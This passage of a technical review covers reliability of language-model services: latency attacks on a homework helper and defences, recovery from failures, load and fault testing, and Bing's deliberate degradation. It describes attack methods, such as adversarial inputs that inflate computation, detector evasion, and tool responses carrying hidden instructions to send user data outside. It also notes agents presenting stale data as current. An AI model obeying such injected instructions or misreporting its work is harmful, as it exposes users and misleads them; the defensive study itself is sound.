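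The researchers simulated a cloud server that could handle about 36.5 requests per second, using processing times measured on a data-centre processor. Twenty-five ordinary users, 12 of them logged in, together sent about 11.5 requests per second to the cloud. The attacker added 25 per second, spread over 250 anonymous identities, which brought the server to full capacity.

| Defence | p99, logged-in users | p99, all ordinary users | Ordinary anonymous requests rejected |
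|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit per account | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for logged-in users | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without global limit | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with global limit | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Priority alone protected logged-in users but made the overall p99 three times as long as with no defence. The global limit cut the p99 for all ordinary users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but it also raised the rejection rate for legitimate anonymous requests from 2.8% to 52.1%. The p99 doesn't reflect these rejections because it covers only requests that the cloud accepted.

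The 13 ordinary anonymous users together sent about 6 requests per second to the cloud, and the attacker sent 25. The global limit allowed about 15 of these 31 requests per second, so it rejected about half of them, regardless of who sent them.

A rejected user still got the small device's own answer. Gu and colleagues estimate that relying on those answers lowered accuracy across all ordinary users from 89.7% to 85.5%. In the homework helper, the equivalent fallback would be a smaller model or a textbook page. Rejecting half the requests would then do far less harm than showing half the pupils an error.

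In further simulations, a plain global limit for anonymous users did almost as well, with a p99 of 94 milliseconds and the same share of rejections. The full design matters when the operator loosens the limit to reject fewer people. At the loosest setting, logged-in users had a p99 of 76 milliseconds under the full design and 1,623 milliseconds under the plain limit. Since pupils log in to the helper, most of them would be in the protected group, but so would attackers with stolen accounts, whom the researchers did not consider.

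### A defence that only moves the failure

In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked chains of models in which one model's output determines which model runs next. In their traffic-monitoring system, a detector sends each car it finds to a number-plate reader, which needs about 32 times as much computation as the model that handles people. The attack alters the pictures so that the detector reports many cars that aren't there.

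For a batch of ten pictures, the attack raised calls to the plate reader from 6 to 9,315 and cut throughput from 0.578 to 0.006 pictures per second. Li and colleagues first raised the confidence that the detector needed to report an object. This helped little, because the detector reports the attack's phantom objects with high confidence. When they also processed objects in batches, throughput rose to only 0.018 pictures per second.

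They then limited the queues between the models to 100 items and dropped whatever did not fit. Throughput recovered to between 50% and 69% of normal, but the system discarded 96.1% to 96.7% of the detections. With the same queues and no attack, it discarded none. An operator who watched only throughput would have seen the recovery but not the lost detections.

Most of the discarded detections were phantoms, so the test did not directly measure how many real cars the system would miss. But a full queue drops real and phantom cars alike, and Li and colleagues expect the same losses among real cars in mixed traffic. Short queues helped the overloaded server that Isaacs and colleagues simulated, but they help less when an attacker can fill them with worthless items.

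Li and colleagues proposed giving each path through the system its own budget, but did not test the idea. Too many cars would then use up the plate reader's budget and trigger a visible alert, without necessarily affecting how the system handles people. The operator would still have to decide which detections to discard.

### Enforcing limits or detecting attackers

The main argument for limits is that they make no judgements, so an attacker cannot fool them. Someone who knows the helper's output limit still cannot make the helper exceed it. Detectors can fail badly under the same conditions. Gu and colleagues' survey reports that ReasoningBomb prompts got past three detection methods 98.4% to 99.8% of the time.

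GateDrain tested twelve ways to clean images before the small device processed them. Against an attacker unaware of the cleaning, the best method reduced the share of images sent to the cloud to 85.6%. When the attacker took the cleaning into account, the share returned to at least 99.8% with every method.

Limits have weaknesses that better detection could reduce. They apply equally to an attacker and a pupil with a hard problem, and no fixed number of reasoning steps suits every legitimate question. An attacker can also stay just below the limit at every stage and still overload the whole system. In the TrackShield test, caps alone left 79.6% of frames late, and only adding monitoring and deletion solved the timing problem.

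Detection can also help the operator find a compromised account and restore normal limits for everyone else, but its success may depend on luck. Li and colleagues trained a filter to recognise AESOP's pictures and tested it on five mixtures in which one picture in a hundred was adversarial. The filter caught the adversarial picture in three mixtures, keeping throughput normal, but missed it in the other two, where throughput fell by more than half.

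An operator therefore has good reason to set hard limits on worst-case resource use and to use detection to decide which users get stricter limits. An undetected attack can then consume no more than the hard limits allow, and a false alarm need only slow a pupil down instead of locking her out.

The survey, from September 2026, found that none of the defences it reviewed had faced an adaptive attacker trying to cause delay, although the GateDrain study, which it covers, did test attackers who knew about Bounded Escalation. These attackers spread requests over up to 2,500 identities, adjusted their rates to the limits, and sent requests in bursts. The p99 latency for logged-in users stayed below 90 milliseconds, and attackers received at most 59% of the cloud's work. No test combined the best images, identities and timing in a single attack.

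Later work has filled little of this gap. The October 2026 paper on TrackShield leaves adaptive attacks untested and names the uncapped stages as possible targets. In the November tests by Miao and colleagues, changing network addresses was enough to defeat address blocking. Zhang and colleagues note that many other published methods for shortening answers are designed to save money rather than to resist attack.

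### Recovering from a broken component

When a machine that runs a language model fails, the service loses the KV caches of unfinished answers and the machine's capacity to generate new ones. *LUMEN* (2026) describes two standard ways to recover interrupted answers. Other machines can reprocess each prompt from the beginning or restore a saved copy of its cache. In both cases, the failed machine does no useful work until it has reloaded the model.

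Researchers disagree about whether interrupted requests or lost capacity matter more when a server fails. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) argues that the main loss is capacity. A server can usually rebuild an interrupted request within seconds, but a failed copy of the model takes minutes to restore. Operators therefore routinely keep spare processors. Often only the software has crashed and the processor still works, so engineers may be able to shorten the recovery.

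A calculation for the helper supports this view. Suppose four copies of the model can each handle 10 requests per second, 34 requests arrive per second, and each answer takes 4 seconds. If one copy fails, about 34 answers are interrupted. The other three copies can handle only 30 requests per second, so a backlog of 1,200 builds up during a five-minute reload. Clearing it takes another 200 seconds after the reload, provided pupils do not add retries. A fifth copy would prevent the backlog.

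*GhostServe* (2026) points out that recomputing the cache takes much more computation when a request has millions of tokens. But saving a full copy of every cache can exhaust the host computer's memory and make the service less reliable, so the paper proposes lighter copies. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) describes a system that copies caches in the background so that another machine can continue a user's session without a restart.

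*FailSafe* (2025) deals with models spread over several processors, where losing one processor can stop all of them. The system backs up the caches and recovers the missing weights on demand, which made recovery 183 times faster than with standard methods. It also achieved up to twice the throughput of those methods when the number of working processors was irregular.

When another machine takes over a failed machine's requests, it can spread the damage if an adversarial input caused the failure. The helper machine can limit this by allowing each request only one recovery and counting the repeated work against the same budget. A pupil whose harmless question was on two failing machines in a row would then have to ask again.

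## Tests before release: load, injected faults and hostile inputs

Only testing can show an operator in advance whether a homework helper's fallback page or spare copy of the model will work when pupils need it. A test needs a result that counts as failure. A contract that promises a helper "robust under attack" doesn't define one, so almost any outcome short of total collapse would satisfy it.

### Turning a promise into a test

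To make the promise testable, the operator specifies the load and the type of attacker the system must withstand. It then sets limits on how long an ordinary pupil may wait, how much worse the answers may become and how soon normal service must return, and decides what happens to text that the safety filter cannot check. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends similar criteria for every failure scenario: which fallback should start, how much capability may be lost and how long recovery should take.

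The operator can estimate how large an attack to plan for. Suppose the helper runs five copies of its model, which together handle 50 ordinary questions per second, and receives 34 per second on the evening before an exam. By the memory formula of Nie and colleagues, a question that gets the maximum answer of 1,500 tokens takes up about 5.4 times as much memory over its lifetime as one that gets the usual 300. The spare capacity of 16 ordinary questions per second is therefore enough for about three hostile ones per second. If the rate limit allows each account 30 questions an hour, an attacker needs roughly 350 stolen accounts to use up that capacity. The operator might promise normal service during an attack from 200 accounts, and also test with 400 to see how the helper fails.

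### Load tests with realistic questions

In a load test, a program simulates many users. It helps to measure the idle service first. Yuan and colleagues sent 18 requests to a commercial model under low load and found that a reply took about 3.3 seconds plus 18.7 milliseconds per output token. If the helper rented that model, any answer longer than about 890 tokens would exceed the browser's 20-second limit even with no other users.

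A ramp test raises the request rate in steps until response times start to climb. In a typical example, *BanaServe* (2025), a paper on a serving system, went from 1 to 20 requests per second after a 60-second warm-up that filled the caches. It capped every answer at 512 tokens, so its results do not cover longer answers.

A spike test suddenly raises the load, then lowers it and measures whether the service recovers or stays overloaded, as it did in the simulations by Isaacs and colleagues. The test can reproduce such a failure only if the simulated pupils retry as real browsers do and keep sending questions on schedule even when earlier ones are unanswered. A test program that waits for each answer before sending the next question slows down along with the server, which hides the overload.

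A soak test holds a moderate load for a day or more. It can reveal faults that build up slowly, such as memory that a program never releases or a log that fills the disk.

All three tests can mislead if the test requests are unrealistic. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's model service. They then estimated how many copies of a model were needed to handle ten minutes of real traffic within set response times. For one response-time target, a conventional test that matched the overall request rate and lengths gave an estimate of 12 copies, but the real traffic needed about 24. A test that imitated individual customers gave an estimate of 25.

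The conventional test failed because a few large customers, each with its own typical request lengths, sent requests in bursts, so the mix of lengths changed at busy moments. In the helper, thirty pupils might open the same worksheet at the start of a lesson and paste in the same long passage.

A load test that uses only the average answer length can underestimate waiting times. Xiang and colleagues found that answer lengths mostly followed an exponential distribution, with many short answers and a few very long ones. Suppose service time is proportional to answer length and averages *m*. For a given arrival rate, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula makes the average wait in a simple queue proportional to the average squared service time, *E*[*S*²]. This is 2*m*² for exponential lengths but only *m*² if every answer has the same length. A test that gives every answer the average length, say 300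 tokens, would therefore show half the true wait.

Testers should increase the load by adding simulated pupils instead of replaying recorded traffic faster. Users of one reasoning model typically sent a follow-up about 100 seconds after their previous message. Compared with the original traffic, Xiang and colleagues' simulated traffic was far burstier when they scaled all the gaps between requests, but steadier when they kept the gaps within each conversation.

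Load tests for agent workloads need sessions recorded from real agents. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) reports on preparing four large models for release. When tested with such sessions, the systems reached about half the concurrency and 60% of the throughput that public recordings had suggested. The sessions also revealed that requests were unevenly distributed among machines, before the problem could affect users.

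### Adding hostile requests to ordinary traffic

A hostile-load test adds adversarial inputs to ordinary traffic and measures the effect on ordinary users. The attacker's own delay matters much less, because someone who requests an endless answer and waits for it has not necessarily harmed anyone else. The attacker's delay also predicts other users' delay poorly, as the isolation test by Wang and colleagues showed.

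In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues recommend measuring ordinary users' response times and goodput, the rate at which their requests finish on time. Testers also need to record how many requests finish at all, because response times don't include rejected requests.

Testers can add hostile requests to the ordinary traffic or replace some of the ordinary requests with hostile ones. Adding them imitates a real attack, but any extra traffic slows a busy server, so a slowdown may not be due to the hostile content. Replacing ordinary requests keeps the total constant, so any change comes from the content of the inputs.

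In the GateDrain study, Gu and colleagues simulated 50 requests per second, half of them hostile, with four arrival patterns. During the attack, ordinary users' p99 latency was between 1.6 and 1.8 seconds for every pattern, compared with 133 to 757 milliseconds without an attack. The reported slowdown factor therefore varied widely, mainly because the baseline did, so a pass limit is more useful in seconds than as a factor.

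### Five things to report about a latency attack

The September 2026 survey by Gu and colleagues lists five things that every test of a latency attack should report. The last column shows how each one applies to the helper.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's access, knowledge and number of attempts | 200 pupil accounts, no knowledge of the model, 30 questions an hour each |
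| Cost measure | A count of work that does not depend on the machine, plus the time on named hardware and software | 1,500 output tokens; 16 seconds |
| Baseline | The ordinary work used for comparison, and whether it is an average or a hard case | 300 tokens on average; about 1,380 for a long answer |
| Downstream effect | The consequence for the whole service | Share of other pupils' answers that take over 20 seconds |
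| Interaction with defences | The limits and monitors active during the test | Output limit and rate limit switched on |

The same attack can look severe or trivial depending on the baseline. If the helper's answer lengths are exponentially distributed with an average of 300 tokens, one ordinary answer in a hundred exceeds about 1,380 tokens. An adversarial answer of 1,500 tokens is five times the average but only 9% longer than this 99th percentile.

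The downstream effect shows whether the amplification matters, mainly by showing whether answers still meet their deadline. The operator can use the last item to decide whether switching on a simple cap is enough or whether the attack gets past every existing limit and needs a new defence.

### Breaking parts on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break one component and watch how the rest of the system responds. Chaos engineering does this in the live service. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes how engineers state a hypothesis about the system's resilience, inject a fault and observe the effect. Netflix's ChaosMonkey, for example, randomly shuts down servers to check that the system replaces them automatically.

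Testing in the live service requires no realistic copy, but real users suffer if the system doesn't behave as predicted. AWS advises running experiments outside the live service at least once a month, with quarterly "game days" on which staff also practise using their alerts and procedures. For a product used by children, a copy is the better place to start, although some large services, such as Bing, test capacity live.

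The tester simulates an outage at the main model's provider by cutting the helper's connection to it. The smaller model should take over with the same standing instructions and filters, and pupils should see a notice. The tester then restores the connection and times the return to normal.

A slow safety filter can be harder to handle than one that is down. A filter that is down often produces an error at once, which triggers the fallback, but a slow one delays every answer until a timeout. At 34 questions per second, a filter that takes 8 seconds keeps 34 × 8 = 272 answers waiting. The tester checks that the helper stops waiting after, say, 2 seconds and then shows no unchecked text, even if it has already streamed part of the answer.

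The tester simulates a tool that returns bad data by replacing the retrieved textbook passages with passages from the wrong chapter or an outdated edition. The helper passes if it detects the mismatch or reports that it lacks a suitable source.

Each run with an injected fault needs a matching run without it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) used the same inputs for both in its 275 controlled runs, which covered faults in tools, model calls and safety checks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), another stress test for agents, injects timeouts and rate limits, and also rewords users' requests and corrects them halfway through.

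A per-step fault rate is hard to interpret without the number of steps in the task. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults with a set probability λ at each step that uses a tool. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one grows with the number of steps, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. At λ = 0.1, a question that needs one search has a 10% chance of a fault, while an agent's task with six tool calls has a 47% chance of at least one.

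### Errors that agents notice and errors they miss

*AgentCheck* lets a developer test an agent by recording all the tool responses in a normal run and replaying them with exactly one changed. Mazumder and Lia (2026) used it to put five agents through 120 scenarios each. The best passed 105 and the weakest 77. On average, the agents passed 92% of the scenarios in which a tool visibly malfunctioned, for example by timing out, but only 48% of those with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or missing data. When asked for India's current population, three of the five gave the 2011 census figure as current, although the data included the year.

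Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. On stale data, its score stayed at 3 or 4 because retrying does not refresh the data. Mazumder and Lia wrote the silent-fault scenarios themselves, with only ten for each kind of fault, and they treat the finding as a hypothesis.

A larger experiment suggests that agents also cope badly with visible errors. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based their mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 public projects that connect tools to models. About 71% of the faults were explicit error messages. Across 1,350 runs, some with faults and some without, the faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

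In AgentCheck, an agent passes a timeout test by reporting the problem, whereas Iannillo and colleagues scored how well the agent completed the task, which may be impossible if the tool never recovers. Over 90% of their faults were permanent, so their study shows little about brief ones. For the helper, an honest "I can't reach the textbooks" should count as a pass.

The results also show why testers should not just count finished runs. Agents finished 93% of runs with faults and 98% without, so most of the damage would not have shown up in that count. One agent answered a unit-conversion task from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling it, although it had not used the tool. The larger of the two models kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, but the uncertainty is wide enough that it could still have a modest advantage.

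AgentChaos injects faults into the model's replies rather than into tool results. According to the project's page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, cutting replies short did the most harm, and developers' tools correctly identified the cause only 4.3% of the time. A truncated reply can pass for a complete one, so it may not trigger the retry that usually follows a server error.

On one set of programming tasks, the faults lowered the success rate of a system built as a fixed pipeline by 46 to 49 percentage points, compared with 15 to 24 for three other designs. The pipeline did worst with all four models, but the order of the other designs varied. A system of debating agents lost more than the remaining two designs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but less than either with GPT-5.2. This contradicts the page's conclusion that the ranking was identical with all four models.

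Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, also found that design mattered more than the choice of model. In a study of more than 29,000 runs, they dropped, delayed or altered messages between cooperating agents. About a fifth of failures gave no immediate sign of trouble, rising to 76% when part of a message was missing. In one layout, agents could often get the same evidence by another route, and 53% of tasks succeeded despite the faults. In the two layouts without such a route, only about 3% did. Switching to the better layout rescued 19% to 27% of failed cases, while changing the model rescued less than 5%.

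### Actions that stop halfway

Some faults occur after an action has taken effect. Suppose the helper can submit homework, and the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. A retry may submit the work twice. If the helper instead wrongly assumes the submission succeeded, the pupil may miss the deadline.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted an agent's actions at chosen moments and checked a separate record of what had happened. Simple set-ups repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials, and a version with full safeguards never did. One safeguard was a label on each action that let the receiving system ignore repeats, but the label alone was not enough for recovery. In all 100 trials where the agent's software did not also check with the receiving system after a crash, it could not determine whether the action had happened.

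The full safeguards cut throughput to about one-seventh that of the simplest version, which failed open. When faults stopped the software from writing its records, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved. A simple check that failed closed blocked all 100 unauthorised actions with no measured loss of speed. Xu used a small database on a single machine, so the slowdown could differ in a real school system. A test of the helper should count duplicate submissions, missing submissions and submissions with unknown outcomes.

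### Red teaming

In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail as an attacker would. Skilled attackers who adapt to a defence usually find a way through, so a report that no attack succeeded means little unless the operator also states how hard the team tried. The release plan should set the team's access, goals and working time in advance.

The team should try to trigger refusals and delays as well as harmful answers. It should also attack the system's degraded modes, for example by overloading the filter before sending a harmful request.

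Every successful attack can become a permanent test. AgentCheck supports this by replaying the same fault after a developer changes the agent. Its scenarios include tool responses with hidden instructions to send a user's data to an outside address. The five agents passed an average of 7.8 out of 10 of these scenarios. Replaying old attacks only tests for known vulnerabilities, so a human or automated red team still has to look for new ones, as the experiments with GPT-5.6 showed.

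### A test plan for the homework helper

The plan below uses the figures from the start of this section. The limits are illustrative, and schools might choose stricter ones.

| Test | Conditions | Pass limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 5 to 50 questions per second over an hour | At 34 per second, p99 for the first token is at most 3 s, and 99% of answers finish within 20 s |
| Spike | 60 per second for 10 minutes, then 20 per second for 30 minutes | At most 20% of questions during the spike get a textbook page instead of an answer; normal response times return within 5 minutes |
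| Soak | 20 per second for three days | p99 on the last day is within 10% of the first day's |
| Hostile load | 34 per second plus 200 hostile accounts | Other pupils' p99 for the first token is at most 5 s; the helper rejects at most 1% of their questions |
| Main model down | No connection for 15 minutes at 34 per second | The smaller model takes over within 10 s and gets at least 90% as many of 300 set questions right |
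| Slow filter | 8-second delay for 15 minutes | No unchecked text appears in 300 trials; a textbook page and a helpline number appear within 5 s |
| Bad retrieval | Wrong or outdated passages for 100 questions | At most 5 answers present the wrong material as fact |
| Red team | Four people with pupil accounts for two days | No seriously harmful answer |

If the helper misses any limit, the operator does not release it. The operator should also check that the limits are achievable. For example, if the spike test sends 60 questions per second and the five copies can together answer only 50, at least 17% of questions will go unanswered, so the helper could not meet a 10% limit on unanswered questions.

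In the hostile-load test, the 200 accounts add 1.7 questions per second, which create as much load as about 9 ordinary ones. This brings the total load to the equivalent of 43 ordinary questions per second, or 86% of the helper's capacity of 50. With 400 accounts, demand exceeds capacity, and the helper cannot be expected to meet the same limits. It should still shed load, keep its filter working and recover within five minutes of the attack's end.

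### Testing again after each change

A new model can fail a load test even if it gives better answers. Suppose it writes 400 tokens on average instead of 300. The helper's capacity, calculated with Nie and colleagues' formula, falls from 50 questions per second to about 37, only slightly above the exam-evening peak of 34. If the operator rents the model, an update by the provider can have the same effect.

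Further guidance from AWS recommends making the failure tests a compulsory stage of every release and adding new scenarios each quarter from real incidents.

When the results change, the tester has to separate a real decline from chance. Suppose the old version answers 80% of 300 questions correctly and the new one answers 77% of another 300. The standard deviation of the difference is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/300) ≈ 3.3 percentage points,

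so a drop of 3 points could easily be chance. Giving both versions the same questions reduces this noise.

Agents vary even more, because they may take different steps each time. Gretz and colleagues found that, at the 95th percentile, live repeats used up to 4.98 times as many input tokens per session as the original recordings, while replayed recordings used at most 1.18 times as many. Replays are therefore better for comparing the speed of two releases, but only live runs show whether agents still solve their tasks. They also found that live, replayed and artificial workloads each exercised parts of the serving software that the others missed.

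### What it means to find no failures

Suppose the tester sends 300 independent questions while the filter is slow, and no unchecked text appears. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* trials without a failure leave a rate of up to about

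3/*n*,

which statisticians call the rule of three.

A failure rate of 1% may be far too high. If the filter were slow all day and the helper received 10,000 messages, 100 of them could get unchecked answers. To support a limit of one in 10,000, the tester would need 30,000 trials without a failure. Even one failure widens the range. In one GateDrain experiment, Gu and colleagues had 999 successes in 1,000 trials, and the exact 95% interval included failure rates up to 0.56%, more than five times the observed rate.

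The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated questions. Real use also changes over the day. In Alibaba's records, the average prompt was up to 63% longer in one period of the day than in another.

The rule does not protect against an attacker who searches for the failing case. Suppose one wording in a thousand gets a harmful answer from the helper. A test with 300 random wordings has a 74% chance of finding none. An attacker who tries 1,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 20 accounts sending 30 questions an hour each, that takes under two hours. An attacker who uses each reply to improve the next question may need far fewer, and can then reuse the successful wording repeatedly.

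## Measurements of a live service that degrades on purpose

Tests before release cover only the loads and faults that the testers thought of, and a live service also meets others. Microsoft's search engine Bing has over a billion monthly users and too little spare capacity to absorb every surge in traffic, so about twice a week it deliberately reduces its service. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the control system that does this, the High Load Optimizer, and an incident from before Bing had it.

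### A ten-minute spike that took four hours to clear

Microsoft released a feature that made extra calls to a shared service running AI models. The feature had passed a trial on a small share of traffic, where capacity was sufficient. After the full release, one data centre was close to its limit when a load spike of under ten minutes pushed it over. The shared service cut back its work, as designed, and stayed available. But the programs that depended on it kept calling at the same rate and began to have delays and errors.

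Bing's engineers track stability, the percentage of repeated queries that return identical results under the same conditions. It fell from about 90% to 63% and took over four hours to recover. They also measure the relevance of results with OneDCG, which fell by 1.11 points, more than twice the loss that Microsoft now accepts. Relevance kept dipping for another two days whenever load rose, until engineers removed the extra calls. An operator who watched only availability could have missed this metastable failure.

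### Why separate protections combine badly

Each Bing service had its own reserved capacity and its own rules for cutting back, so no service could starve another. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Overload Control for Scaling WeChat Microservices*, show with simple arithmetic why such protections can still fail together. If a request needs *K* calls, and overloaded services reject each call independently with probability *p*, the request succeeds with probability

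(1 − *p*)ᴷ.

Suppose the homework helper sends two searches for every question, one through textbooks and one through worksheets, and needs both results. The search service can handle 50 searches per second. If 50 questions arrive per second, it receives 100 searches and rejects half of them at random. Only a quarter of the questions, or 12.5 per second, get both results. If the helper had turned away half the questions before searching, the other 25 per second would have succeeded. Random rejection halves the useful work because the service spends much of its capacity on questions that fail.

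WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app, avoids this with a system called DAGOR, which makes the rejections consistent. Each request gets a priority on arrival, and all the calls it triggers inherit that priority. Logging in ranks highest, and payments rank above messages because users complain about payment outages 100 times as much. DAGOR ranks requests of the same type by a number calculated from the user's identity. The calculation changes every hour so that the same users are not always rejected first.

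A WeChat server counts as overloaded when requests wait more than 20 milliseconds on average before it starts processing them. It lowers its target for admitted requests by 5% for the next period and notifies the servers that call it, so they can reject requests it would refuse before sending them. WeChat's engineers also tried basing each request's priority on the user's login session, but users who got errors tended to log out and back in, which gave them a new priority and added to the load.

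### Cutting features instead of requests

DAGOR decides whose requests get through but leaves the answers unchanged. Klein, Maggio and colleagues (2014), in *Brownout*, instead proposed dropping optional parts of an answer, such as an online shop's recommendations. A setting called the dimmer, Θ, gives the probability that a page includes the optional part. A controller regularly measures the average response time *t*, compares it with a target *T*, and changes the dimmer to

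Θ + (1 − *c*)(*T* − *t*)/α,

where α is an estimate of how strongly the dimmer affects the response time, and *c*, between 0 and 1, makes the controller more cautious as it rises. Suppose the target is 1 second, but pages take 1.6 seconds when 80% of them include recommendations. The estimate of α is then 1.6/0.8 = 2. With *c* at 0.5, the controller lowers the dimmer from 0.8 to 0.65. In a test shop, this method allowed about ten times as many users before the service became overloaded. Removing all recommendations allowed 20 times as many, but then nobody saw any.

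Brownout keeps response times steady even when a machine is short of capacity. Papadopoulos, Klein and Maggio point out that a load balancer which relies on response times can then no longer detect how overloaded each machine is.

*Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Meta in which engineers mark features that staff can choose to switch off in an emergency. Facebook might, for example, list comments by time instead of ranking them with a model. The switches are grouped into three levels, meant to cut a product's demand by 5%, 10% and 20%. Meta tests them on small groups of users and, every quarter, on all users. During a combined test of several products, users submitted more problem reports than usual. In one experiment at the most severe level, time spent in the app fell by 11%.

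Staff take time to respond to a surge. When demand on Facebook began to rise unexpectedly at about 5 a.m. one day in October 2022, staff switched on the first level of degradation at about 6:35 and the second at 7:15. A response that slow would miss some of Bing's surges, which last only ten minutes.

Some Meta products have hundreds of switches, too many to test in every combination. Even 12 services with three settings each have 531,441 possible combinations. HiLO limits Bing's web search to six combinations.

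### How HiLO chooses a degraded mode

Microsoft calls the six combinations product states and labels them L0 (normal service) to L5. Each state fixes the setting of every participating service, usually about a dozen for one kind of search. When a state reduces the work a model's service does, it also reduces the work that other programs send to the model, which nobody had arranged before the incident.

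Engineers build the states in advance. Each service's team lists the work it could skip and measures the savings and the loss of quality. It then agrees with the teams that call the service on how they will reduce their demand. Finally, product owners combine the settings into states. They test each state as a whole, first on copied or artificial traffic, then on 0.5% of users for one to three days, and then on 1% and 5%. The process often takes weeks or months. One service had more than 90,000 small workflows, and analysing them took three months.

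Every service reports a load factor, a number that rises as the service gets closer to overload. Engineers base it on whatever limits that service, such as GPU use for a model or queue length for a service limited by its network. HiLO combines the reports and selects one state every two minutes, moving to more restrictive states as load rises. When load falls, an adjustable damping factor slows the return to normal to reduce the risk of an immediate second overload.

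Requests do not pass through HiLO, so searches continue if it fails. Each service always applies the stricter of HiLO's setting and its own local one. Without HiLO, the services fall back on their local rules, so Bing loses coordination but keeps its basic protection.

Local rules also have to handle overload in the two minutes between decisions. Suppose the homework helper can answer 50 questions per second and demand jumps to 60. After two minutes, 1,200 questions are waiting. Answering them takes 24 seconds, but the pupils' browsers time out after 20. A helper that copied HiLO would therefore still need a limit on its queue.

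### What users lose at each level

The table shows the savings for a ranking model and for a service that reorders results. The two lose similar amounts of relevance. The last column shows the separate states for Copilot Search, Bing's conversational search.

| State | Calls to the ranking model | Processor use for reordering | Relevance loss, in points | Copilot Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | −3% | −5% | Under 0.1 | Its tab moves to the right |
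| L2 | −7% | −10% | Under 0.1 | Additional suggestions disappear |
| L3 | −13% | −23% | Under 0.1 | "Positional features" disappear |
| L4 | −22% | −33% | 0.1 to 0.25 | The tab disappears |
| L5 | −29% | −36% | 0.1 to 0.25 | No such state |

Web search makes these savings mainly by considering fewer documents and fewer variants of each query. Microsoft had also validated a version of the ranking model with fewer layers for L4 and L5, but had not yet deployed it. Skipping the model would lower relevance by far more than 0.5 points.

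Copilot Search saves capacity by removing features that call the model, so fewer people use the model. The homework helper could do the same by hiding its "suggest another exercise" button before it shortens any explanation. Risvik and colleagues show which states Copilot Search entered during one overload but give no measure of how good its answers were.

A small loss of relevance can hide larger losses elsewhere. On desktop computers, a measure of fresh content fell by 11% in L1 and 15% in L2. On phones, users reworded their searches 3.5% more often in L1, a sign that the first results had not satisfied them. The paper gives these user measurements only for the two mildest states. OneDCG also doesn't measure safety. A homework helper's smaller model could score as well on a set of science questions but give worse replies to a pupil in distress.

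### Nine surges in January

In January 2026, HiLO handled nine surges in user traffic, which peaked at 1.02 to 2.38 times the normal maximum and lasted from about 10 minutes to three hours. Every data centre kept its availability above 99.95%. Relevance fell most during the largest surge, by 0.425 points against a limit of 0.5. Bing always spent less time in a degraded mode than traffic spent above its normal maximum, because HiLO responds to the load on the services rather than to traffic.

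These figures show that the system met its targets, but not how much HiLO contributed. Availability had been above 99.95% under the old local rules too. Risvik and colleagues compare the 1.11-point relevance loss in the earlier incident with a 0.14-point loss in a later overload that also involved a model, but the two events differed in other ways. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a set of capacity tests at about twice the normal peak in two data centres. Relevance fell by only 0.05 and 0.02 points without HiLO, and not at all with it. The share of searches that failed to produce results differed more clearly, and in one data centre it rose sharply towards the end of the test without HiLO. Traffic increased gradually in these tests, which is easier to handle than a sudden surge.

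All of this comes from Microsoft engineers writing about their own system. They have data no outsider could collect, but they also chose which events to present.

### A shortage that HiLO could not fix

Microsoft later took a large US data centre offline for maintenance for more than 30 hours, and two others took over its traffic. One of these spent 83% of its 16.7 degraded hours in the two mildest states. The other had too little capacity for a model that needs many graphics processors. There, HiLO reduced the load and then returned towards normal service, which overloaded the model again. This repeated for hours until engineers added capacity. Relevance never fell by more than 0.38 points, but results became less consistent.

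Stronger damping would have reduced the oscillation by keeping the service degraded for longer. Microsoft decided against it because long periods of degraded service cost it more revenue than repeated attempts to recover did. A school might choose differently, because a helper that switches between two models every few minutes could contradict itself within one lesson.

Successful degradation can also hide a capacity shortage. Bing once degraded daily in several data centres for more than two weeks because one model had too little capacity. The problem looked minor because relevance and error rates stayed within their limits. Microsoft now tracks how often, how deeply and for how long Bing degrades, and treats unusually deep or long degradation as an incident in itself.

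None of the published tests includes an attacker trying to manipulate the load signal. Someone who sent enough demanding queries might keep a whole data centre in L3 or L4. That would take less traffic than causing an outage and could look like an ordinary busy day. HiLO can degrade low-priority requests first, which would limit the harm to other users if the attacker's requests had low priority. An attacker who kept the load near the threshold between two states might also cause oscillation like that seen during the maintenance.

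### Weaker answers, notices or refusals

A person who gets slightly worse search results can scroll down or search again, but a weaker answer from a chatbot is harder to notice. Providers differ on whether an overloaded service should give weaker answers.

Anthropic states in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) that it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The company published the postmortem after bugs had accidentally made some answers worse. Its claim is hard for outsiders to check. When Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code later lost quality, one commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) suspected that the real motive had been to cut costs.

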